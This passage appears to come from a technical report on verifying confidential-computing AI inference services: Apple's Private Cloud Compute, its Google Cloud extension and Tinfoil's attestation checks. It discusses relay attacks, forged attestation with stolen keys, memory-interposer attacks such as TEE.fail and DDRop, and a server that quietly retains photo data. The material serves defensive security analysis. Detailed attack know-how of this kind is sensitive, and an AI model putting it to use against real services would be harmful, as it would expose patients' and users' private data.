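Apple's Virtual Research Environment boots PCC software in a virtual machine. In 2024 it needed a Mac with an Apple chip, at least 16 GB of memory and a preview version of macOS 15.1. A researcher who wants to know what happened to the doctor's letter could proceed as follows:

1. List the releases in the log and select one.
2. Verify that the log is consistent with the version from the last check.
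3. Download the release's binaries.
4. Compare their hashes with the measurements in the log entry. A mismatch would show that Apple had published something other than what it logged.
5. Boot the release and send it requests, which a demonstration model answers.
6. Attach a debugger or modify the software to observe what it stores, what it logs and where it sends data.
7. Compare the release with the transparency records on a device that used PCC, to confirm that the device accepted the same software.

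Step 2 does not rule out a split view. To detect one, researchers would have to compare their tree heads with one another and with those on users' devices.

The guide's contents list also mentions a research variant of the software and a technique called shadow tunneling, which replaces the applications on a node with proxies the researcher controls. According to *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026), researchers can load their own cryptexes and give programs any permissions they like. They cannot run their own software on Apple's production nodes.

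The virtual node differs from a production node in several ways:

| | Production node | Virtual node |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple's server | A virtual machine on the researcher's Mac |
| Secure Enclave | Part of the chip | Simulated |
| Boot process and kernel | As released | Adapted for virtualisation |
| Programs above the kernel | As released | The same |
| Graphics processor | The server's own | The Mac's, shared through macOS |
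| Model | Apple's production model | A demonstration model |

The same programs handle the letter in the virtual machine and in production, so the virtual machine is well suited to testing whether they store or leak it. It is less useful for studying the lower layers because it runs an adapted kernel. Researchers can read the production kernel in the published image but can't watch it run. The virtual machine also provides no evidence about how Apple certifies its hardware, how its load balancer behaves or which settings its operators apply to live nodes.

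### What inspection has found

The most serious published finding came from this environment. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in the software that sets up a node as it boots. An attacker could use it to write files with full administrative rights and send the node's telemetry (operational data about requests) to a server of the attacker's choice. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found the flaw, according to Amir's *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (2026).

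The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), describes the attacker as somebody in "a privileged network position" who may be able to leak sensitive information. Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3. The award equals the maximum Apple offered in 2024 for accessing users' request data from such a position. Apple also offered up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that ran arbitrary code on a node with arbitrary permissions.

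An outsider found a serious flaw that Apple had missed, which supports Apple's decision to publish its images and tools. The flaw also shows that a match with the log is not enough to establish that a release is secure. The flawed program was part of the releases Apple had logged, so a device comparing measurements would not have rejected it on that basis. The record lists every release before the fix as affected. If that is literally true, the flaw was open to inspection from 2024 onwards and took well over a year to come to light.

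Dittmar and colleagues examined the system from the other end. They confirmed that iPhones and Macs use the PCC protocol and that a program on the device validates the node's attestation. Then they altered the tokens stored on their own devices and watched how Apple's servers responded:

| Test | Expected from Apple's documents or source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine one device's credential with another's one-time tokens | Rejection, because the tokens come from a different credential | The request succeeded |
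| Use a one-time token again | Rejection | It worked between two and five times |
| Replace the whole credential with zeros | Rejection | The request failed |
| Replace only the credential's signature with zeros | Rejection, because the source code validates the signature | The request succeeded |

None of these results exposes the doctor's letter. The checks control who may use PCC, and an attacker would still need valid one-time tokens. A separate finding affects anonymity, because each token has a stored random value that connects it to the device's long-lived credential. Anyone who has the token, the random value and the credential can tell which requests came from the same device. Apple limits this risk by giving all three only to the node that processes the request.

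The signature test matters most for linking the source code to the server. A reviewer reading the published source would conclude that nodes reject an invalid signature, but they do not. The researchers think the check exists but Apple has not activated it, which would fit the chapter on settings in Apple's guide. Another possible explanation is that the compiled program differs from the source. A reproducible build would rule that out, but without one the reviewer has to examine the machine code.

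### Who certifies the nodes

A device accepts a node's measurements because Apple has certified the node's keys. If Apple, or somebody who controlled its certificate authority, certified a key on an ordinary server, that server could present the measurements of a well-reviewed release while running different software. Neither the log nor the published images would reveal the deception, because the false measurements would match them.

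Mortensen also notes that nodes could share identity keys, keys could be generated by a weak method, or every machine could have the same trivial private key. He does not suggest that Apple has done any of this. *OpenPcc* objects that the same company makes the chips and runs the service. This makes such failures harder to rule out.

Apple replies that its procedures make a false certificate hard to issue. It takes high-resolution images of each server's components during manufacturing, before sealing the server and activating a tamper switch. When the server reaches the data centre, several teams check it again using independent records, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple certifies the keys only after these checks, and the keys depend on a secret unique to that node's Secure Enclave.

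Apple (2026) adds detail in a SOC 3 report, the public version of an outside auditor's examination of a company's controls. The certificate authority is offline, and issuing certificates requires a ceremony with people from three separate Apple teams. A program collects each new node's measurements and compares them with the log. The node must pass five validation checks to get a certificate. The program also confirms that the devices holding the signing keys have issued no certificates outside these ceremonies.

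The auditor concluded that the controls were effective from 1 May 2025 to 30 April 2026. An earlier report, Apple (2025), covers the year from 31 July 2024, so there is no gap between the two periods. The newer report has clear limits:

- The auditor gives no opinion on the performance or integrity of Apple's AI services, or on its wider management of cybersecurity risk.
- The auditor did not examine the three companies that provide physical security at some of the data centres.
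- Only Apple's management, members of its programme for security researchers and its enterprise customers may rely on the report. Anyone else may read it at their own risk.

These controls protect well against one dishonest employee, who would need help from two other teams and would have to deceive the observer. They are weaker against Apple itself, which employs all three teams and commissioned the audit. If a government ordered Apple to secretly certify a false node, the doctor's device could not detect it.

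### When logged software keeps what it sees

Even with an accurate certificate, a device can verify only which software is running. Husain and Nguyen tested what could remain hidden despite this check, using Apple Reference Image, a newer PCC feature that proves a photograph came from a genuine iPhone camera. The phone sends the raw sensor data to PCC, which verifies the camera's signatures and turns the data into an ordinary JPEG. The node needs the unencrypted picture to do this, however well the phone encrypted it for transit.

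The researchers built two small servers and a client on an ordinary computer. Both servers processed photographs in the same way, but the second also computed a gradient (the numbers a machine-learning program uses to adjust a model) and kept part of it. The researchers put the measurements of both servers in a simulated log. The client accepted both servers, and they returned identical files for all 27 test photographs.

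The part that the second server kept took up about 48 KB per photograph. This is the space needed for one four-byte number for each of the three colour values in a picture of 64 × 64 pixels:

64 × 64 × 3 × 4 = 49,152 bytes

The researchers reconstructed the reduced picture almost exactly from these numbers, with no pixel value off by more than 0.00000006. A server could therefore delete all the photographs, as promised, and still keep the information in them.

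The researchers acknowledge that their experiment does not show that Apple does this. The result also follows largely from the setup, because they approved the second server themselves and no reviewer examined its code. On PCC, reviewers could find such a program once Apple published the image containing it. The program would also need a way to get the numbers out of the node or preserve them across a restart, and Apple restricts both.

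Still, the experiment disproves the common inference that software in a public log must be harmless. Husain and Nguyen recommend that Apple state explicitly that it does not learn from the photographs, restrict storage and outgoing connections, and disclose everything it retains. They also recommend that outsiders verify this. Disclosure and outside verification seem most useful here, because PCC sends sensor identifiers and some of the photograph's metadata to Apple, according to Apple's privacy notice for the feature. A reviewer therefore has to establish what data that channel can carry.

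### Google's servers and Nvidia's GPUs

In June 2026, Apple extended PCC to machines it neither builds nor operates. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that the most demanding requests, such as those involving complex reasoning or tool use, now run on Google Cloud. The servers have Intel processors with TDX, and Nvidia says they use its Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode. On these servers, PCC runs in confidential VMs. A separate confidential VM holds the attested keys, isolated from outside input.

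In addition to using a confidential VM, Apple requires that outsiders be able to verify everything on these servers from the firmware and the host's operating system to the guest and its applications. TDX normally treats the host's software as hostile and does not measure it. Apple includes it partly because of side-channel attacks, in which software elsewhere on the machine infers secrets from effects such as timing. Ivan Krstić, who leads Apple's security engineering, told a conference that the attestation covers both guest and host, according to Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026).

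Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google developed an open-source host stack so that outsiders can inspect it. Google says the advances from this project will benefit all its cloud customers, but it has not said whether those customers will be able to rebuild the host software and get the same measurements.

Several companies' keys now contribute to the evidence:

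| Company | Role |
|---|---|
| Intel | Its processor attests the confidential VM |
| Nvidia | Its GPU attests its own firmware and confidential mode |
| Google | Its Titan chip provides a root of trust for the server and its boot process |
| Apple | Its signature approves the software that devices will accept |

Apple requires attestation that depends on at least two independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised. A forger would need both vendors' keys, or a flaw in both products. Apple does not list which vendors vouch for which component. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet, which should make it harder to secretly add a server.

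This partly answers the objection about Apple's control of the keys, since other companies make the chips that attest to these machines. *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, objects that the new nodes lack Apple's Secure Enclave, that Apple keeps the signing key, and that nobody outside Apple can reproduce the build. The first complaint matters little to a hospital that distrusts Apple as much as Google. The other two are fair, because Apple alone still decides which software its devices accept, and it has announced no reproducible builds for these servers.

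According to the blog, Trail of Bits found serious flaws in "the same stack" at WhatsApp. That phrase overstates the similarity, because WhatsApp's servers use AMD's processors and the two systems share little beyond Nvidia's technology. But WhatsApp's worst problems came from files and settings that its measurements did not cover, and Apple's new design has many more components where Apple could make the same mistake.

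Apple says that all five of its original requirements apply unchanged, including verifiable transparency, which would mean a log entry and a published image for every release. In June it said that all binaries for Google's servers "will be published", along with research tools and access to live nodes in a research mode. It also said that the protections would reach their full extent only gradually over a summer preview period. The security guide was due for an update later in 2026, and the contents list that ConductAtlas recorded has no chapter on Google Cloud.

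## Checking a live server from the client

Once the expected measurement is in a public log, the hospital's client can check the live server before sending a patient record. The client needs the server's attestation report, the certificates for the chip's key, the signed log entry, and the public key at the other end of its connection. This example assumes the hospital's summarising service runs on Tinfoil, because Tinfoil publishes its configuration files, the workflow that computes M, and the source code of its client.

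### From a configuration file to a signed measurement

The service describes its server in a file called tinfoil-config.yml, which it keeps in a public GitHub repository. This shortened version follows the GPU server in Tinfoil's *Example configs*, with invented names and hashes:

```yaml
cvm-version: "1.2.3"
cpus: 8
memory: 65536
gpus: 1
models:
  - name: "summariser"
    mpk: "bb22…"
containers:
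  - name: "server"
    image: "registry.example/server@sha256:aa11…"
    runtime: nvidia
    gpus: all
```

When a developer tags a release, a GitHub workflow called measure-image-action hashes this file, puts the hash cc33… in the kernel command line, and computes the launch measurement dd44…. It then signs a statement that contains dd44… and identifies the release's deployment file by its digest, ee55…. The workflow has no permanent signing key, so Sigstore issues it a certificate naming the repository and the workflow, and records the signed statement in its public log. The statement, the certificate and the proof of logging make up the Sigstore bundle.

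At boot, code in the VM checks the configuration file against cc33… and the weights against bb22…, and also checks the GPU. The VM generates two key pairs, one for TLS and one for encrypting requests directly. It puts a hash of the TLS public key and the encryption public key itself in the report data, and requests an attestation report.

| Value | What it identifies | What the client does with it |
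|---|---|---|
| aa11… | The container image with the inference server | Accepts it as part of the configuration |
| bb22… | The model weights | Accepts it, and relies on the VM to check the weights |
| cc33… | The configuration file | Accepts it as part of M |
| dd44… | The launch measurement M | Compares the workflow's value with the processor's |
| ee55… | The deployment file | Checks that the signed statement names it |
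| ff66… | The TLS public key, as a hash | Recomputes it from the live connection |
| 7788… | The public key for encrypting requests | Reads it from the report and encrypts to it |

The client therefore verifies signatures and compares values, but it never computes M. It trusts the workflow's signature as evidence that this configuration leads to dd44…. Tinfoil considers rebuilding the VM image too slow to do for every connection, so it leaves auditors to confirm that the image matches the published source.

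The signature also does not cover the server program's source. Tinfoil requires a public configuration, but customers can keep their container image and its source private. If they do, dd44… still commits the service to the image aa11…, regardless of what program the image contains. To link aa11… to its source, the hospital needs separate provenance or a rebuild.

Reviewers should read the configuration as carefully as the code. According to Tinfoil's *Configuration reference*, M covers an environment variable if the file gives its value. If the file gives only the name, the operator supplies the value at deployment. If the configuration permits outgoing connections and such a variable holds a logging address, the operator could redirect prompts without changing M. The cvm_admin setting gives a container control over the whole VM, including the other containers and their secrets. The example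 above has no network section, so the inference server cannot reach the internet.

### Eight checks before the first record

The client can fetch the evidence from a proxy that Tinfoil runs. AMD's hardware or Sigstore's system signs every item, so the proxy can withhold evidence but not forge it. The client should make the following checks and send nothing if any of them fails.

1. Certificate chain. The client contains AMD's root certificate and uses it to verify the intermediate certificate, which in turn certifies the chip's signing key. It should also confirm that AMD has revoked neither. Without this check, an attacker could generate a key on a laptop, sign a report containing dd44…, and pass the laptop off as an AMD server.

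2. Report signature. The client checks that the chip's key signed exactly the report it received. Otherwise an attacker could take a genuine report and certificate from any AMD server and overwrite the measurement with dd44….

3. Firmware version. The client compares the chip's firmware versions with a minimum. An attacker who could skip this would run the reviewed image on a chip with an old, flawed firmware and use the flaw to read the VM's memory. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* warns that the host can update the secure processor's firmware at any time. AMD's report lists the versions at launch and at signing separately, and the client should set a minimum for both.

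4. Debug mode. The client reads the launch policy and rejects a VM that permits debugging. The host could otherwise decrypt the VM's memory while M remained dd44….

5. Measurement. The client verifies the Sigstore bundle, reads dd44… from the signed statement, and compares it with M in the report. Without this comparison, the host could run any software on a genuine and fully updated chip.

6. Builder and repository. The client checks that the certificate in the bundle names the expected repository and workflow. Anyone can add entries to Sigstore's log, so an attacker could copy the workflow into another repository, point the configuration at a malicious image, and get a valid bundle for its measurement.

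7. Freshness. The client checks that the evidence is recent. An attacker could otherwise present an old report from a machine whose keys somebody has since stolen.

8. Session key. The client hashes the server's TLS public key and compares the result with ff66… in the report. If it skips this, an attacker can read everything by relaying the connection.

A verifier may perform some of these steps only partially. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*, which examined a comparable system for Intel's TDX, lists incomplete debug checks and missing revocation checks among its findings.

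The measurement check on Intel's chips covers several registers, so it is also easy to get partly wrong. The combined format in Tinfoil's *Attestation document specifications* has one value for AMD and two for Intel, RTMR1 and RTMR2. MRTD and RTMR0, which depend on the firmware and the machine's configuration, appear to belong to a separate list of hardware measurements. A client that compared only the values in the combined format would accept altered firmware, which could record false values in RTMR1 and RTMR2.

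For the builder check, an older Tinfoil guide uses Sigstore's command-line tool, cosign, to require a certificate for the release workflow in the right repository. But the guide's pattern accepts that workflow on any branch or tag. If somebody with write access could run the workflow on an unreviewed branch, the client would accept the result. The attackers at Red Hat exploited a similar gap. A stricter client would also require an approved release tag or digest.

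Freshness is harder to define because a nonce in the report data proves only that the chip signed the report after the client's request. The other contents may be older, as IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) points out. On AMD's chips, for example, M always describes the launch, even in a newly signed report.

Tinfoil's version 2 reports have no room for a separate nonce, because the TLS key's hash and the encryption key take 32 bytes each and fill the 64-byte field where it would go. The VM requests the report at boot, so an attacker can replay it later. Replaying it is useless without the private keys. But if somebody extracts those keys through a hardware flaw, clients will still accept the old report after the service has repaired every machine. Tinfoil is testing a third version that requires "freshness witnesses" for both the code and the platform, by default no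 more than seven days old.

Tinfoil's JavaScript client shows the user only five results: fetching the release digest, verifying the code, verifying the server, comparing the measurements, and verifying the certificate. Verifying the server covers the first four checks in the earlier list. A success at this step does not show which firmware version the client required, so a reviewer has to look that up in the client's code.

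### How a relay attack fails

Suppose the service's staff try the relay attack that Gu and colleagues analysed, placing an ordinary server in front of the confidential VM. They control the service's domain, so they can get a valid web certificate for their own key, whose hash is 9999…. Their server passes on the VM's genuine report, so the first seven checks succeed.

The eighth check exposes them because the key that the client's connection uses hashes to 9999…, while the report contains ff66…. The staff could present the VM's own certificate instead, but a server has to sign part of the TLS handshake with the matching private key, which exists only in the VM's encrypted memory. Without that key, their server could only forward the encrypted traffic, not read it.

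This works only if the check applies to the connection that carries the record. A program that verified the server over one connection and sent the data over a second might reach a different machine the second time. Tinfoil's *client* (2026), a Go library, refuses any connection whose key differs from the verified one. The VM generates new keys at each boot, so the client has to start the verification again after a reboot. Tinfoil (2026) also offers a local proxy that repeats the verification whenever the certificate changes and rejects requests if the verification fails.

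An attacker could also boot Tinfoil's open-source software on their own AMD server. M would be dd44…, and the report would contain that machine's real key. Tinfoil keeps such machines from posing as its own by having each VM request a web certificate for a tinfoil.sh address, with a hash of the attestation report in the certificate. The attacker cannot get a certificate for that domain. This protection matters to the hospital because M does not identify the machine's owner, who can physically attack the hardware.

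The IETF draft standard *Attestation in TLS/DTLS* (2026) would bring attestation into the TLS handshake. The TLS software gives the trusted hardware a nonce, called the "attestation binder", which the evidence must contain. This would combine the last two checks, but the server's private key must still stay inside the trusted hardware.

### Encrypting the request for browsers

JavaScript in a web page cannot inspect the certificate of its own connection, so a browser-based client cannot make the eighth check. Tinfoil's answer is to encrypt the body of each request with HPKE (Hybrid Public Key Encryption), a standard method for encrypting data to a public key:

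1. After the other checks succeed, the client reads the VM's encryption key, 7788…, from the report data.
2. It generates a one-time key pair and combines the private half with 7788… to get a shared secret.
3. It derives an AES-256 key from the secret and encrypts the patient record.
4. It sends the encrypted record, with the one-time public key in a header.
5. The VM combines that public key with its own private key, gets the same secret, and decrypts the record. It encrypts the summary before returning it.

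The staff's relay would now receive a record that it cannot decrypt, whatever certificate it used. If the relay offered the client a different encryption key, that key would not match the one in the report.

HPKE also allows an honest intermediary, such as a hospital gateway that authenticates doctors and adds the service's access key without seeing any records. But the headers and the request's address remain readable along the way, so the hospital must not put a patient's name or number in either.

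### When the first server passes the record on

Customers of Tinfoil's own inference service connect to a router, which runs in a confidential VM and forwards each request to a VM with the right model. The router reads the requests, so the client verifies it as described above. The router verifies the model's VM and encrypts the request to that VM's attested key.

Tinfoil compiles into the router's program a list that assigns each model to a GitHub repository, so M covers the list. Tinfoil concludes that it cannot point a model at different code without publishing a new router release, but this is true only of code in a different repository. According to Tinfoil, the router looks up the latest release of the assigned repository and accepts a machine that matches it. Tinfoil could therefore publish new code for the model in the same repository, and the router would start using it without any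 change to its own M.

Pinning the router's release therefore does not pin the model server's. Over the verified connection, the hospital can fetch a list of the releases currently in use from the router, and each response includes the name of the machine that produced it. This information is more useful for an investigation than for the client, because the client learns the machine's name only after it has sent the record. If the hospital wants to approve every release in advance, it should ask for a dedicated server that its client can verify directly.

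### Accepting updates without accepting old flaws

Suppose reviewers find that release 1.2 writes parts of each prompt to an unprotected disk, and the service fixes this in 1.3. The log still contains the entry for 1.2 with a valid signature. If the client accepts any logged release from the right repository, the service's staff can boot 1.2 again and collect the prompts.

The client could instead accept only the digest of release 1.3. It would then stop working as soon as the service moved to 1.4, perhaps during an urgent security update. Several rules lie between these two:

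| Rule | Does it stop a return to release 1.2? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any logged release | No | The service can choose the flaw it wants |
| One pinned digest | Yes, if the pin is for a later release | The client stops at every update |
| Minimum version | Yes, once the client has the new minimum | The service cannot retreat from a faulty new release |
| Expiry | Yes, once the approval of 1.2 runs out | Every client stops if nobody renews the approvals |
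| Revocation list | Yes, once the client has the list | An attacker who blocks the list keeps 1.2 usable |

A client can store the highest version number it has encountered and reject anything lower, but a newly installed client has no stored version to compare against. The version number must also be part of the signed statement, or the host could relabel an old release as a newer one. A client that cannot fetch a recent revocation list should refuse to connect, so that blocking the list stops the service instead of letting clients keep using a flawed release.

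Tinfoil's *CLI*, the guide to its command-line tool, describes four ways to name an acceptable release: by repository alone, by repository and version tag, by repository and digest, or by all three. As with container images, a digest is safer than a tag. A client that names only the repository accepts any release with a current freshness witness, even if it isn't the latest. If somebody renewed the witness for 1.2 an hour before the reviewers found the flaw, clients could keep accepting that release for almost seven days. That is better than WhatsApp's window of about three weeks for a VM image. But if the service controls the issuing of witnesses, dishonest staff can keep 1.2 current for as long as they like.

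The hospital can avoid most of the conflict by pinning a short list of digests instead of one. Its reviewers approve 1.4 and add its digest to the list, the service switches over, and the hospital removes 1.3's digest a day later. This requires the service to announce releases before it uses them.

Tinfoil's tool can enforce such a list for customers' own containers. It keeps the accepted configurations in a file on the user's computer and normally asks before adding a new one. In "frozen" mode it refuses unknown configurations without asking. This is better for a hospital, because a doctor waiting for a summary will probably click yes if asked. Another option skips this check for a single command, and the hospital should keep it out of its scripts.

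The hospital should also raise its minimum chip firmware version after AMD fixes a serious flaw. If it does so before the service has updated its machines, its client will have no server to connect to, so the hospital and the service should agree on a deadline in advance.

### Who supplies the code that checks

These checks are useless if the attacker wrote the client, which is a practical problem for any service that people use through a web page. *Building a Browser-Native Verification Stack for Tinfoil* (Servan-Schreiber and Berra, 2025) describes how Tinfoil moved verification into the browser. The first version was an 80 MB download that sometimes delayed the page by more than 15 seconds, and the current one is just under 50 KB. But Tinfoil's server supplies this code at almost every page load. It could send one doctor a page that skips the checks and copies the text, and the doctor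 would be unlikely to notice.

Servan-Schreiber and Berra acknowledge that web applications have no viable defence against an attacker with lasting control of the server. The panel that shows users the verification status does not help, because it displays a document sent by the surrounding page, and a malicious page can send one that falsely shows every check as passed.

Their planned remedy is WEBCAT, a browser extension from the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The extension compares a page's code with a manifest the developers have signed and logged, and blocks the page if the two differ. In February 2026 they were still adding it to Tinfoil's chat page. The doctor would then depend on the extension, which changes less often than a web page and comes from an organisation independent of the service.

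Until then, the hospital is better off with a client on its own machines. It can have somebody review a particular version, build it from source, and install that build everywhere. Tinfoil (2026) makes the review easier by listing the files that contain the root certificates, the measurement comparison and the Sigstore checks. Updates need the same care. The tool's update command compares the download with a published checksum, but Tinfoil notes that the user still trusts GitHub and the publisher. An attacker who could replace the program in a release could probably replace the checksum too.

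The local proxy lets the hospital's existing software use one reviewed client. By default it accepts connections only from the same computer. If the hospital opens it to other machines, the documented setup sends records to the proxy over unencrypted HTTP, so the hospital has to protect that part of its network itself.

A hosted verification service receives the evidence, checks it, and returns a verdict. Intel's *What's New* presents its Trust Authority as an independent verifier for Google's confidential VMs, so that Google does not have to vouch for itself. Tinfoil rejects such third-party services because it considers them circular. That objection is right if the inference provider runs the verifier, but too broad if an independent company does. The client must trust that company, however, and must still compare the measurement and the session key itself, because the verifier does not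 see the client's connection.

Phala's *Verify the Platform* describes a verifier for dstack servers that runs as a web service and checks the firmware, debug mode and operating system image. The verifier is effectively a local client if the hospital runs it, but if Phala runs it, the hospital is trusting the provider's report of the results.

Besides reading the log, outside monitors can connect to the server every few minutes and verify it as a customer would. But the service could send the monitors to a machine that passes verification and send one doctor to a machine that would fail it, so the client still needs to do its own checks.

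| Method | Whose code decides | Does it check the doctor's own connection? |
|---|---|---|
| Web page from the service | The service's, possibly different at each visit | Only if the page is honest |
| Local client | The version the hospital reviewed and installed | Yes |
| Hosted verifier | The verification company's | Only if the client compares the session key itself |
| Outside monitor | The monitor's | No |

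The hospital can help monitors by sharing its client's verification records. Tinfoil's tool can save the time, server name, release digest, measurements and keys for each verification, and a monitor could search these records for a release that no other customer had encountered. Tinfoil's web certificates also leave a public trace of every boot in the certificate logs. However, each certificate contains only a hash of the attestation report, so an auditor also needs the report itself. Tinfoil does not provide a supported tool for reconstructing the verification from these logs.

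## Deciding how far to rely on a chain that passes every check

Even if all eight of the hospital client's checks succeed, a patient record can leak, either because the attestation report is false or because the report is true but the reviewed software is unsafe.

### What an attacker can do with a stolen signing key

Someone who extracts the signing key from one AMD server can forge attestation reports on an ordinary computer with no memory encryption. They enter dd44… as the measurement, a current firmware version, a policy that forbids debugging, and the hash of their own session key. AMD's certificate for the chip is genuine and the Sigstore bundle is public, so the client connects and the attacker reads the record.

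If a key is stolen, the reviewers' work is still correct. Rebuilding the source still leads to dd44…, and the log still contains the entry, but the machine they describe may not exist. A stolen key also undermines attested builds.

The attacker also needs to receive the hospital's traffic. The service's staff already control the domain, but anyone else has to redirect the connection. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying attestation evidence to a connection, and none stopped an attacker from diverting a client to a compromised machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The relay attack on Tinfoil failed only because the private key never left the VM, and that condition no longer holds on a compromised machine. M identifies the software but not the machine, so an attacker can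 use one compromised server to impersonate any server that runs the same image.

Evidence from the GPU does not help either. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used a forged Intel report to run GPU workloads with no protection. They passed Nvidia's check by presenting evidence from a GPU in a different computer.

### Cheap attacks on server memory

Older SGX processors could protect only 512 MB of memory. Intel gave up some of the protection to raise that limit to 1 TB, and AMD's server chips have similar gaps. On these chips, the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same bytes, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The processor also cannot tell whether memory is up to date, because old data still decrypts correctly.

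Most of the attacks below use an interposer, a small circuit board between the processor and a memory module. The attacker also controls the server's software.

| Attack | Platforms | Equipment | Effect on attestation | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Under $10 | Faked reports | AMD released a firmware fix |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Compromised attestation | Out of scope |
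| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel signing key obtained | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel signing key obtained; on AMD, a key belonging to software in the VM | Out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | False measurement in a genuine TDX report | The researchers told Intel and AMD in advance |

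The BadRAM attack tampered with a chip on the memory module, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. Battering RAM got around AMD's fix the following year, The Hacker News (2025) reported. The WireTap attack took less than 45 minutes and TEE.fail took about 15, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at Ritual, a blockchain company that relies on this hardware.

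*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no stolen key. The researchers used a device that drops some writes to memory, which let them overwrite the launch measurement of a VM they controlled. Intel's own software then put the false value in a valid report. The attack worked even in TDX's stronger memory-protection mode.

On AMD, TEE.fail extracted a signing key from the encryption library OpenSSL running inside a VM, but did not extract the chip's attestation key. For an inference server, this may be nearly as bad, because a TLS private key is also a signing key, and an attacker who had it could present the VM's genuine report as their own.

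Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 among the affected platforms and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that a microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions) cannot change the memory encryption, so existing servers will stay vulnerable for as long as they run.

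The vendors' position matches their documentation. But inference providers sell this hardware as protection from the people who run the servers, including some who can physically open them.

### Attacks that use only software

Some attackers do not need to open the server. AMD's chips derive a different signing key for each firmware version by hashing a secret seed again and again. In simplified form,

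seed for version v = H(seed for version v + 1)

Firmware at version 5 can therefore compute the keys for version 4 and below, but not for version 6. A client that requires version 6 is safe from an attacker who exploits a flaw in version 5.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed at the top of this chain from an EPYC Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP. An attacker with the seed can sign a report for any firmware version, so the client's minimum version no longer protects the hospital.

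AMD replied that it saw no need to act, because the attack starts from a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* states that firmware from 2021 fixed that flaw. This is a weak answer, because whoever controls the server can reinstall the older firmware, and AMD designed the versioned keys to make reinstalling it harmless. The hospital's client should refuse Milan processors, which it can recognise from AMD's certificates.

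*Mior* (2026) affects a much newer chip. Researchers at ETH Zurich interfered with the secure processor as it set up the memory protections, then copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, so the chip signed reports that described the harmless image. In a separate test, they read and changed a protected VM's memory in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). They tested one Zen 5 processor and consider the two previous generations potentially affected.

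AMD's SEV firmware for Mior is dated 12 August, and AMD planned to send the platform firmware to server makers in December 2026. Operators must then get the update from those makers and install it.

*SKYFALL*, from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, describes an attack that reads data left behind in the processor's cache. The team used it to recover a disk-encryption key from a test VM. The attack does not forge reports, but a client would still see a valid report from a machine that was leaking data.

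### Which attackers each reply stops

Firmware updates stop software attacks by a cloud administrator, provided the attestation report shows the new version and the client requires it. For example, AMD fixed a flaw that could let attackers load malicious microcode, and a VM can confirm the fix in its report. Updates do not repair the memory encryption, and they cannot help a Milan chip once someone has extracted its seed.

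Controlled data centres stop outsiders and make an attack harder for a single technician. The Ritual engineer describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical control at Google's sites, and argues that installing an interposer there would involve too many people to stay secret. DDRop weakens this argument, because its device takes minutes to install and the rest of the attack happens in software. Physical controls also do not stop the company that runs them, or a government that can give that company orders.

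The engineer is especially worried about secret legal orders. US authorities issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, and a company that receives one may not tell its customer. Those letters demand records, so their number is weak evidence of how often a government forces a company to tamper with a server. The engineer also suspects that chip makers keep the root keys of their processors, though he admits this is speculation. If they do, a government could use those keys and traffic from the cloud company to carry out the forgery described above.

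Proof of a machine's location stops an attacker who breaks open their own server at home. Intel has specified a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre operator signs the identifier of each processor it controls. When the engineer wrote, Intel had not yet released the tools for this, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Microsoft Azure added its own statement to its evidence. Google added no such statement to the reports from its TDX and SEV-SNP machines, so anyone could run Google's published firmware on their own server and produce evidence that looked the same.

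A group called Proof of Cloud sends people to verify that a provider has particular processors in its possession. It also plans to link each processor's identity to a TPM, using a method from the paper *Proof of Cloud* (2025), but has not deployed this. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter option, which is to accept only processors on a list. An AMD report identifies the chip, so the hospital's service could publish such a list in its log, much as Meta logs the certificates of its processors.

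None of this stops a technician who extracts the key from a listed server and uses it to forge reports elsewhere, because those reports still carry the listed chip's identity. It also doesn't stop an operator who signs false endorsements.

Location also complicates the advice to rent a whole server so that outsiders can predict M. Smaller hosts such as OVH offer whole servers without adding their own firmware, but they didn't prove where their servers were either. The hospital should therefore ask who guards the building as well as who wrote the firmware.

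Routing that hides the user's identity, as in Apple's system, stops an attacker who has compromised one server from choosing whose records to read. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, written when Apple announced the system in 2024, judged that identifying users through the load balancer would be too costly for anyone but a state. It also warned that an attacker who controlled the nodes and the load balancer could probably fake the statistics that auditors use to detect unfair routing.

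Random routing protects one patient much better than it protects a hospital. Suppose a service has 1,000 servers, one of them compromised, and the hospital sends 200 records a day. Each record has a 0.1% chance of reaching the bad server. The chance that at least one record does so is

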